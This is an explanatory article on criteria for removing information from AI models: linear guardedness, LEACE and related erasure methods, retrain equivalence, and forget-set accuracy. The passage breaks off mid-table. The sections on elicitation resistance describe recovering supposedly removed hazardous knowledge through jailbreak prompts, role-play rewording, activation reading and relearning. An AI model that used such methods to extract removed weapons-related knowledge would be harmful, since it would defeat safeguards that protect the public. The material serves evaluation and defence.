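# Success criteria for removing information from AI models: linear guardedness, retrain equivalence, forget-set accuracy and resistance to elicitation

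## What does it mean to say that something has been removed from a model?

Removing information from an AI model means altering a trained model so that it no longer holds, or at least no longer reveals, something it learned in training. The information may be an attribute such as a person's gender, the records of a customer who has asked a company to delete them, a copyrighted novel, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A trained model has no entry for the customer or the novel that an engineer could find and delete like a file on a disk, so anyone who claims to have removed something needs a test to support the claim.

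Researchers mainly use four tests of removal. Depending on the test, information counts as removed if a simple classifier can no longer read it from the model's internal numbers (linear guardedness), if the model matches one that never trained on the material (retrain equivalence), if the model answers questions about the material no better than guessing (near-random accuracy), or if a determined tester cannot bring the material back (resistance to elicitation).

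### Weights, representations and probes

A neural network consists mostly of *weights*, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its weights make "Paris" the most likely next word. Because the weights hold what the model has learned, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) hold in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, that removing knowledge requires changing the weights. They use *suppression* for the weaker aim of keeping the material out of the model's outputs, even though the model may still encode it.

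A model's weights stay the same while it is in use, but its *representations* change with every input. A representation is the list of numbers (a vector) that the model computes for an input at a given layer. For the word "nurse" in the sentence "The nurse picked up the phone", a model might compute a list of several thousand numbers at its tenth layer and a different list at its eleventh. People cannot interpret these lists directly.

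To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a *probe*, a separate classifier that takes the representation and predicts some property of the input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and a probe that tries to tell from that model's representations whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), researchers usually run labeled samples through the model, record the activations at one layer, train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, and then score it on examples it was not trained on. A *linear* probe is the simplest kind. For each possible label, it multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

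The *forget set* is the training data to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest. If a hospital withdraws 200 patient records from a training set of a million, the 200 are the forget set and the other 999,800 are the retain set. The *retrained reference* is a model trained with the same procedure on the retain set alone. It shows what the original model would have been like without the hospital's records.

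### Where the two traditions came from

Concept erasure, the editing of representations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them, grew out of work on bias. A word embedding assigns each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined embeddings trained on Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", the sort of regularity that makes embeddings useful, but also nearly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer". The team found a direction in the vector space that captured gender and removed the component along it from gender-neutral words such as "nurse", while leaving words such as "brother" unchanged. They worried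 that a search engine using such vectors to rank pages could put John's page above Mary's when the two differed only in the name.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) stated the more general aim of "guarding" an attribute, meaning that no classifier of a chosen kind could predict it from the vectors better than by always guessing the most common label. Their examples included an applicant's race, gender and age, which should not affect decisions about hiring and loans, as well as innocuous properties such as verb tense.

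Interpretability research, which tries to explain how models arrive at their outputs, used the same operation for a different purpose. A successful probe shows that a representation contains some information but not that the model uses it, which Belinkov treats as one of the main weaknesses of probing. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to test whether a model uses a property, by erasing it from the representation, running the rest of the model on the edited version, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model predicts missing words just as well after the difference between nouns and verbs has been erased from its representations, it was probably not relying on that difference. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of the same name, gives both fairness and interpretability as motives, and researchers still erase concepts for interpretability, as in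 *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025).

The phrase has since acquired another meaning in work on image generators. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes erasing a concept as stopping the system from producing certain images, such as nudity or pictures in the style of Van Gogh. By this standard, erasure succeeds when those images no longer appear, even if a probe might still find the concept inside the system.

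Machine unlearning began with deletion requests. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They observed that a system computes further data from what a user supplies, and that deleting the original leaves this derived data in place. For example, one of their lab members lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!", and the lab member's phone kept showing him news about the show even after he deleted the search record. Besides privacy, they were concerned with security. An attacker can corrupt a malware detector by slipping doctored examples into its training data, and the operator then needs the detector to forget those examples.

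Data-protection law made this question more pressing. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that deleting a record from a company's database is not enough when a model has already trained on it.

Cao and Yang wanted all later operations to run "as if the data had never existed". Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it is slow. One malware detector in their study took more than a day to retrain in order to forget a single polluted sample. They looked for quicker updates and judged them by speed and what they termed completeness. To measure completeness, they gave the same test inputs to the updated system and a retrained one and counted how often the two predictions agreed. This measure ignored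 whether the predictions were correct, so if the retrained system made a mistake, a complete unlearning method would reproduce it.

Work on language models added another target for removal, hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) proposed unlearning as a defence against people who might use a model to develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models keep the knowledge, and users have found prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. A model without the knowledge could not reveal it even if jailbroken. To measure progress, Li, Pan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without revealing its most sensitive parts.

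Removing knowledge of a topic has to be tested differently from removing specific records. A hospital can list the 200 records it wants removed, but nobody can list every sentence in a web-scale corpus that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology. The forget set for a topic is therefore usually a sample of texts or questions about it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling the removal of knowledge of a topic unlearning and would reserve the word for removing a precisely specified set of training data.

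### The form that the four criteria share

The four criteria developed separately, but each specifies a tester, a quantity the tester measures, and a reference the quantity must match.

A claim that information has been removed needs to specify the tester, because information that is out of reach for one person may be easy for another to get. A member of the public sees only a model's answers, its developer can also record the representations, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can train the model further. Testers also differ in how powerful their methods are. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats erasure as a game in which one player edits the representations to hide a concept and an adversary tries to predict the concept anyway. The adversary in that game is linear, and the paper's conclusion limits the protection to linear adversaries, so the edit may not stop a more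 flexible classifier.

A score is hard to interpret without a reference to compare it with. Belinkov gives the example of a probe with a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 85 percent of the examples carry the same label, a classifier that always gives that label does nearly as well. Similarly, a score above chance after removal does not by itself show that the removal failed. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 percent of the four-option questions about its forget set. That is well above guessing, but a model that never saw the forget set might also score 40 percent, because the rest of its training lets it work out some of the answers.

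Linear guardedness compares linear predictors that see the representation with a predictor that ignores its input. The benchmark in *LEACE* is the "trivially attainable loss", the lowest average penalty a predictor can achieve by returning the same output for every case. If no linear predictor that sees the representation can beat this benchmark, the representation doesn't help linear predictors. The formal definition requires this for every penalty function in a whole family. The score expected from random guessing on a multiple-choice test is a cruder benchmark of the same kind, calculated from the number of options.

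The retrained reference is much harder to obtain, since producing one for a large language model means training the model a second time. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) calls it the gold reference and says it is usually unavailable.

*Elicitation* is any attempt to draw supposedly removed knowledge out of a model. Yoon and colleagues list many methods, such as rephrasing a question, translating it, using jailbreak prompts, changing the activations and training the model a little further. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats robustness to such attempts as a critical part of any evaluation. The simpler of two tests compares the model's score before and after the attempt, as in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), where the attempt includes brief further training on a few samples of the removed material. But further training can also teach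 a model things it did not know, so a stricter test gives the same training to a model that never learned the material and compares the two models.

| Criterion | Tester | Quantity measured | Reference for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness | A linear predictor with access to the representations | Expected loss when predicting the concept | The lowest loss of a predictor that ignores the representation |
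| Retrain equivalence | A comparison of two models, through their weights or their outputs | Distance between the altered model and the retrained one | The retrained model, within a stated tolerance |
| Near-random accuracy | Someone who asks a fixed list of questions and sees the answers | Share of correct answers about the forget set | The guessing score, e.g. 25% with four options |
| Elicitation resistance | Someone with stated access and a stated budget who tries to recover the material | Score on the forget set after the attempt | The score before the attempt, or that of a model that never learned the material |

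A useless model can meet the criteria of linear guardedness, forget-set accuracy and resistance to elicitation. A model whose representations are all zeros is perfectly guarded, and a model that outputs gibberish scores no better than chance and has nothing left to elicit. Retrain equivalence rules out such models, because a model retrained without the forget set still works on everything else. The other three criteria need a second requirement. *LEACE* looks for the smallest edit that achieves guardedness, and Li and colleagues check that their altered models keep most of their score on tests of general ability.

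### One case: a set of virology facts

Suppose a developer has trained a language model on a large corpus that includes 3,000 specialist documents on viruses. Li and colleagues place expert-level virology between general biology, which a model should keep, and knowledge of bioweapons, which it should not have. The developer alters the model to make it forget the 3,000 documents and announces that the model has forgotten them.

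To test for linear guardedness, a researcher first has to turn the removal request into a concept with labels. She might collect sentences that each mention a virus, label each one by whether the virus spreads through the air, and record the model's representation of every sentence at some layer. If a third of the sentences are about airborne viruses, the baseline is a predictor that always gives a probability of one third. The representations pass if no linear predictor that uses them does better. She would need new labels to test for another property, such as the animal in which each virus originated.

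To test for retrain equivalence, the developer would remove the 3,000 documents from the corpus, train a second model by the same procedure, and give the same inputs to the second model and the altered one. The second model may well answer some virology questions correctly, since biology textbooks remain in the retain set. In that case the altered model should answer them correctly about as often, and it would fail the test if it refused to discuss viruses at all.

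Near-random accuracy takes much less work to test. The tester writes four-option questions about the contents of the documents, then checks that the model gets close to 25 percent of them right and that its score on general biology hasn't dropped.

A tester of elicitation resistance starts with a model that may already have passed that quiz and tries to recover the information. He rewords the questions, asks them in another language, or tells the model to play a professor who is setting an exam. If he has access to the activations, he looks for the answers in them. If he has access to the weights, he can try *relearning*, which means training the model further on some of the virology facts and then asking only about *held-out facts*, the ones he left out of that training. If the model answers these questions correctly again, he gives the same training to a model that never saw the 3,000 documents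 and compares how many held-out questions each model gets right.

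## What does linear guardedness guarantee?

In the virology example, the representations passed if no linear predictor did better than one that always gave a probability of one third. "Better" could mean more correct guesses or more accurate probabilities, and each meaning gives a different definition of guardedness.

### Scoring guesses and scoring probabilities

Ravfogel and colleagues measured guardedness by comparing a classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. This test can miss information. Suppose one person in ten has a medical condition, and the representation is a single feature that equals 1 for a fifth of people and 0 for the rest. The condition affects 30 percent of people with a 1 and 5 percent of the others. The best guess for any individual is still "no", so even the best classifier that uses the feature is right 90 percent of the time, the same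 as one that always guesses "no". The condition therefore counts as guarded, although anyone who reads the feature can pick out a group that is six times as likely to have it as everyone else.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, score probabilities instead, using a measure called V-information that they take from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. The V stands for a family of predictors. Here these are log-linear models, which are linear probes that convert their totals into probabilities. The penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. Let Hᵥ(Z) be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach for a concept Z without seeing the representation X, and let Hᵥ(Z | X) be the lowest it can reach when it sees X. The V-information is the difference:

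Iᵥ(X → Z) = Hᵥ(Z) − Hᵥ(Z | X)

In the medical example, the best predictor without the feature has an average penalty of 0.469 bits and the best one with it has 0.405, so the V-information is 0.064 bits. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell call a representation ε-guarded when its V-information is below some small number ε. If the family contained every possible predictor, V-information would equal mutual information, and zero would mean that nobody could learn anything about the concept from the representation. A smaller family makes the condition weaker and easier to meet.

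*LEACE* keeps the linear predictors and considers every non-negative convex loss function. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties; squared error and cross-entropy both qualify. A representation X linearly guards Z if, for every such loss, the best linear predictor does at least as badly with X as with any other random vector. One such vector is all zeros, which allows only a constant prediction, so X can do no better than the best constant prediction, whose loss is called the trivially attainable loss. For cross-entropy alone, the condition amounts to zero V-information.

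### Why equal class means are enough

Checking this definition directly would mean trying every linear predictor with every convex loss. *LEACE* proves that it is equivalent to each of the following conditions, some of which take one pass through the data to check:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor beats the trivially attainable loss.
- Every class has the same mean representation, so E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for each class i.
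- Every feature has zero covariance with every class label.
- Every linear predictor gives the same average output for each class.

The proof that equal means are enough rests on Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor η(x) = b + Ax and any convex loss L, and consider only the examples from class i. Jensen's inequality gives

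E[L(η(X), i) | Z = i] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = i], i)

Because the predictor η is linear, its average output over class i equals its output at the class mean, b + A·E[X | Z = i]. If all the classes have the same mean, this is b + A·E[X] for every class. Within each class, the predictor's average loss is therefore at least that of a constant predictor that always returns b + A·E[X]. This also holds on average over the classes, so no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant one.

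The converse needs only cross-entropy loss. Suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant one, which assigns each class i a probability equal to its overall frequency pᵢ. That constant predictor then minimizes the loss, so the derivative with respect to every coefficient is zero there. For the coefficients that feed into the score of class i, the derivative is E[(pᵢ − 1ᵢ)X], where 1ᵢ is 1 for examples of class i and 0 for all others. Setting it to zero gives pᵢ·E[X] = pᵢ·E[X | Z = i], and dividing by pᵢ shows that the mean of each class equals the overall mean.

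The covariance condition follows because the covariance between feature j and the label for class i is pᵢ(E[Xⱼ | Z = i] − E[Xⱼ]), which is zero exactly when the feature's class mean equals its overall mean.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the guarantee does not cover it. For instance, if class A has examples at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and class B has examples at 1, 1 and −2, both classes average zero, so the position linearly guards the class. Yet the rule "negative means A" gets four of the six right. He, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also rank members of one class above members of the other more often than chance when the class means are equal. Ordinary training would not find such a rule, because the best linear probe under a strictly convex loss gives every example the same score, but a tester who searched for thresholds directly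 could find one.

### LEACE, the smallest edit that equalizes the means

Suppose an edit multiplies the features by a matrix P and then adds a constant vector c, so that r(x) = Px + c. If C is the matrix of covariances between the original features and the class labels, the covariance matrix after the edit is PC. By the covariance condition, the edited representation is linearly guarded exactly when PC = 0.

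Many matrices satisfy this, including one full of zeros. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the edit with the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited representations. The answer has a closed form:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[X])

W is a *whitening* matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of the features' covariance matrix. It transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WC, and it picks out the part of the whitened example that correlates with the concept. W⁺ then undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. *LEACE* proves that this formula is optimal for every distance defined by an inner product, including the ordinary Euclidean one.

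Suppose a representation has two features, x1 and x2, and the concept has two equally likely classes, one with mean (1, 0) and the other with mean (−1, 0). Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Across the whole dataset, the difference between the class means raises the variance of x1 to 2. Only x1 covaries with the label, so the obvious way to erase the concept is to set x1 to zero. The mean squared change is then 2, the variance of x1.

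LEACE makes a smaller change, because x2 holds some information about x1. After whitening, the class means lie at about (0.74, −0.16) and (−0.74, 0.16). LEACE removes the component along the line through those two points, and after unwhitening the edit is

(x1, x2) → (0.5·x2, x2)

It replaces x1 with 0.5·x2, the best linear estimate of x1 from x2. The mean squared change is the average of (x1 − 0.5·x2)², which is 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Since x2 averages zero in both classes, both class means become (0, 0), and a linear predictor can no longer distinguish the classes.

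Both edits move every point horizontally. Setting x1 to zero is an orthogonal projection onto the vertical axis, while LEACE is an oblique projection onto the slanted line x1 = 0.5·x2. Guardedness only determines which directions the edit must remove, so LEACE can project onto a different subspace. Earlier researchers had assumed that an eraser should be orthogonal, since orthogonal projection moves a point to the nearest place in a given subspace.

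LEACE needs labeled examples to fit the formula but can then edit unlabeled ones. *LEACE* also describes Oracle LEACE, which makes a smaller edit but needs the label of every example it edits. In the two-feature case, Oracle LEACE subtracts 1 from x1 for members of one class and adds 1 for members of the other, so the mean squared change is 1.

### The methods that came before

Iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its coefficients map to zero. This removes the component that the classifier uses. Other classifiers can usually still predict the concept from what remains, so the method trains a new one and repeats the projection.

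The two-feature case shows why one round is not enough. A least-squares classifier uses coefficients in the ratio 1 to −0.5, because subtracting some of x2 cancels part of the noise in x1. Removing that direction leaves the class means at (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so the classes still differ. A second round removes the only remaining direction and turns every vector into zeros, which guards the concept but also destroys all other information. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so they can lose more directions before this happens. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, using the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men and the 7,500 most strongly associated with women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, although a small neural network could still recover the gender association.

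*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the repeated rounds with a single projection along the difference between the two class means. In the two-feature case, this method, Mean Projection, sets x1 to zero. It protected gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it disturbed the rest of the space less, changing fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

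R-LACE, the adversarial method from 2022, uses the game between editor and predictor described in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. In the objective, given in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), the predictor chooses its coefficients to minimize the total loss on the projected vectors, and the editor chooses a projection to maximize it. The projection may remove only a fixed number of dimensions. The problem is hard to optimize because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the editor's set of options is not convex. R-LACE therefore lets the editor use such averages too, alternates gradient steps for the two players, and converts the final matrix back into a true projection.

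*LEACE* uses the equal-means condition to determine which earlier methods guarantee linear guardedness. Mean Projection guarantees it for a concept with two classes. Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), which projects out the directions that covary most with the concept, guarantees it if it removes every direction that covaries with the concept. Fair PCA, an adaptation of principal component analysis, guarantees it with suitable settings. All three methods were introduced with weaker theory, and their edits are generally larger than necessary. Nullspace projection does not guarantee linear guardedness for a fixed number of rounds, and R-LACE optimizes toward it but may not reach it.

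Equal class means matter even for methods that try to hide a concept from nonlinear predictors. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the classes' full distributions match, but its training objective does not explicitly force their means to be equal, so the method first applies a version of LEACE.

### Gender and parts of speech in BERT

*LEACE* tested its method on BERT, a language model from 2018, using short biographies labeled with the subject's gender and profession. It edited the final-layer representation of each biography, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the edited representations. Only LEACE reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but nullspace projection did not. LEACE also ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

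The edit only slightly lowered the accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession, from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. It also reduced the classifier's bias, measured as the difference between men and women in how often it recognized a person's true profession. The root mean square of this gap across all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent and the gap to 0.158, undoing most of the reduction in bias.

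This is consistent with the theorem, because linear guardedness makes a linear predictor's average score the same for men and women across the whole dataset, whereas the gap compares men and women within one profession at a time. *Null It Out* had already warned that gender can be guarded in the dataset as a whole while a classifier can still predict it within a subset such as the nurses.

In its second experiment, *LEACE* divided words into 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, erased the category from one BERT layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. The means of 18 categories can differ along at most 17 independent directions, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, but a classifier could still predict the category better than by always guessing the most common one.

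The two methods also suggested different answers about where BERT uses parts of speech. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE did only mild damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to interpret, because nullspace projection deletes hundreds of dimensions and probably removes a lot of other information too.

### Erasing at every layer

After a concept is erased from one layer, later layers can compute it again from other information. *LEACE* therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, and fits the next eraser on the resulting activations. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so the simpler method of fitting every eraser on the unedited model might fail.

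The experiment removed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. It used about 4 million words and word fragments for fitting and as many for evaluation. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the prediction loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is a baseline that predicts words only from how common they are.

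| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, while erasing parts of speech more than doubled the loss in every model. *LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that using SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the LEACE method. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than the baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still benefit somewhat from context, so the edits probably damaged other abilities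 too.

Scrubbing can also make activations grow, because an oblique projection can lengthen a vector. At some layers of some models, they grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. *LEACE* solved this by using a weighted average of its matrix and SAL's, which never lengthens a vector, with just enough weight on SAL's to keep the total variance from growing. The result still guards the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy PC = 0 also satisfies it.

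### Keeping what a task needs

LEACE keeps the edit small but does not account for which parts of a representation a later task will need. If an employer wants to remove gender from CVs before a classifier sorts them by profession, a direction that correlates with gender may also separate nurses from engineers. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the requirement PD = D, where D holds the covariances between the features and the task label. Its method makes the smallest edit that satisfies both this requirement and PC = 0. A June 2025 version of the paper calls the method SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE.

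In the two-feature case, suppose a task label has a covariance of 0.5 with each feature. LEACE's edit, (0.5·x2, x2), halves the first covariance to 0.25. SPLINCE maps (x1, x2) to (x2, x2), which preserves both covariances and still gives both classes the mean (0, 0), but its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.75 for LEACE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that SPLINCE preserves the whole covariance vector, which is stricter than preserving its length, since a vector can change direction and keep its length.

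In this example, the extra requirement makes no difference to a linear classifier trained afresh after the edit. Both edits keep only x2, so the classifier makes the same predictions on either version. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that flatten the same directions, provided that training uses a strictly convex loss and no regularization (a penalty on large coefficients). In representations of chest X-rays, He and colleagues saw the same pattern, where SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

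The choice between the two matters when nobody retrains the classifier, as is usual with large language models. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of Llama models and measured how a profession in the prompt affected the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". They separated the effect of stereotype, which links "plumber" to men, from the effect of factual meaning, which links "waiter" to men. In Llama 2 7B before the edit, one unit on the stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and one unit on the factual scale multiplied them by 15.71, where a factor of 1 would mean no effect.

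LEACE cut the stereotype factor to 0.85 and the factual factor to 12.14. SPLINCE cut the stereotype factor to 0.79 but raised the factual factor to 24.27, well above its original value, so preserving a covariance evidently does not exactly preserve a model's behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 13.43 under SPLINCE and to 7.68 under LEACE. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

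### New data

All these guarantees apply to the distribution from which the eraser's means and covariances come. In practice, researchers estimate these from a finite sample, so the class means match exactly on that sample but only approximately on other data. He et al. measured the difference using four image models and 85 pairs of face-photograph attributes. They trained linear probes on representations edited by LEACE and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it. On the data used to fit the eraser, the probes always scored exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new photographs, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model.

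The shortfall depends mainly on how much data the eraser was fitted on. When the original signal is strong, the squared difference that remains between the class means, measured after whitening, is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. A linear probe tests the erasure only if it is trained and tested on data that the eraser never saw, because the algebra guarantees that a probe trained on the eraser's own fitting data will do no better than chance on that data.

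## What can still be recovered from a linearly guarded representation?

Suppose a representation has two features, and a concept Z has two equally common classes. Examples with Z = 1 are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and examples with Z = 0 are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the representation linearly guards Z, and no linear predictor can achieve an average cross-entropy below ln 2, the loss from always giving each class a probability of one half. But the product of the two features is 1 whenever Z = 1 and −1 whenever Z = 0, so multiplying them recovers the concept without error.

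Guardedness does not limit accuracy, so a linear rule with a hard cutoff can still beat guessing. The rule "Z = 1 if x1 + x2 is greater than 1" is right at three corners out of four, but it does not improve cross-entropy because its one mistake is large. The score x1 + x2 − 1 is on the correct side of zero by 1 at three corners, but on the wrong side by 3 at (−1, −1). Under a convex loss, that mistake adds at least as much loss as the three correct answers remove.

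### Leakage through a classifier's answers

People who erase a concept such as gender from a representation usually go on to use the edited version. They might train a classifier on it to sort CVs by profession, and hope that its answers don't reveal gender. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this holds for a classifier with two possible answers, but that it can fail completely for one with more.

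Their binary theorem concerns linear predictors that can output only two probabilities, a fixed number δ for the class they favour and 1 − δ for the other. If no such predictor can get more than ε of V-information about a concept such as gender from the representation, then none can get more than ε from the yes-or-no answers of a linear classifier trained on that representation. A predictor that sees only a yes-or-no answer can repeat it, reverse it or ignore it, so the classifier and predictor together amount to a single linear cutoff on the original features, which the assumption already limits to ε.

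The four corners are guarded against ordinary log-linear predictors but not against predictors restricted to two probabilities, because a cutoff rule is right three times out of four. A downstream classifier that used this rule would leak information about Z. Everyone who received a "yes" would have Z = 1, compared with a third of those who received a "no", and the answers would carry 0.31 of the 1 bit needed to identify Z. An eraser that only equalizes the class means, such as LEACE, therefore doesn't automatically meet the theorem's assumption.

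A version of the result for accuracy bounds the leak. If the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε, then the rates at which a binary classifier gives each answer can differ between the classes by at most 4ε, summed over both answers. In the corner example, ε is 0.25, so the limit is 1. The cutoff rule reaches this limit because it labels half of the examples with Z = 1 "yes" and none of the others.

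Earlier researchers had argued that, for classifiers with more than two answers, a linear layer applied after erasure could not recover the concept. The last layer of a language model, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, is one such layer. The argument holds for the scores, because a linear function of a guarded representation is itself guarded. It does not extend to the choice of the highest-scoring word, because that choice is not a linear operation.

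In the corners example, a four-class classifier with coefficients α·(1, 1), α·(−1, 1), α·(−1, −1) and α·(1, −1) can reveal the concept. At the corner (1, 1), its scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the first class 99.5 percent. The predicted class therefore identifies the corner, and a second linear classifier only has to learn which two of the four classes mean Z = 1. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of Z, there is a multiclass log-linear classifier whose predicted labels reveal almost all of Z.

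The researchers tested both results on BERT's representations of short biographies, after using R-LACE to remove gender. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked very little about gender on average across 15 pairs of professions. A binary classifier trained specifically to pass on gender leaked more, though still less than the unedited representations contained. With four to eight classes, a classifier trained this way recovered almost all the information about gender. Its classes did not correspond to professions, so the experiment shows what a linear classifier with a few classes can leak when trained to do so. A classifier trained for an ordinary task may leak much less.

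### Nonlinear probes and kernels

Researchers had found that information could survive removal before anyone proved these theorems. In adversarial training, an early removal method, one network learns its task while a second tries to predict the protected attribute, and the first is also trained to make the second fail. As Ravfogel and colleagues recount, Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that this does not remove all the information about the attribute. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing methods for word embeddings cover up gender bias but do not remove it.

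Nonlinear probes can recover even more after linear erasure. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* reports that after linear erasure of gender from GloVe word vectors and BERT representations, a kernel classifier still identified gender with more than 99 percent accuracy. A kernel is a similarity score between two vectors that equals their dot product in some larger space of features. For two features, a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to a space of six features, including the product x1·x2, so a linear classifier in that space can classify the four corners correctly. In the face photographs from the previous section, where linear probes averaged at most 0.554 on new images after LEACE, He and colleagues found that small neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903.

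*Kernelized Concept Erasure* tried to prevent nonlinear recovery by applying R-LACE's adversarial game in a kernel's larger feature space, then training a neural network to map the edited representation back to the original feature space. This protected gender from classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it. According to Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, this happened because linear erasure in a larger space stops only linear predictors in that space.

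Suppose a representation has a single feature, x. Half of class A is at x = −1 and half at x = 1, while half of class B is at 0, a quarter at −√2 and a quarter at √2. In both classes x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so a degree-2 polynomial kernel detects no difference between the class means. But x⁴ averages 1 in class A and 2 in class B, and a rule based on the distance from zero separates the classes perfectly.

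### What nonlinear erasure costs

To stop every possible predictor, an eraser must make the representation statistically independent of the concept. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, measures how far a representation is from independence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Linear guardedness requires each feature to have zero covariance with the class labels. HSIC instead sums the squared covariances between the labels and a very large family of smooth functions of the features. For suitable kernels, this sum is zero exactly when the representation and the concept are independent.

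Obliviator trains a series of small neural networks. Each is trained to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original representation and on the task labels, if available. Between networks, a separate step selects functions of the output that carry other information but do not covary with the concept.

Akbari and colleagues tried to recover the erased information from each representation with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. After erasure with the best earlier method, that accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above always guessing the most common class, depending on the dataset and setup. After erasure with Obliviator, it was about the same as always guessing that class.

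To measure how erasure affects sentiment classification, they used tweets labeled as happy or sad and written in either African-American or Standard American English, which the dataset treats as a proxy for race. They varied how strongly race correlated with sentiment. In the 80% column below, 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones are in African-American English. Each entry is a sentiment classifier's accuracy after erasure has reduced the attackers' accuracy at predicting race to the level shown.

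| Attackers' accuracy on race | 50% (balanced) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
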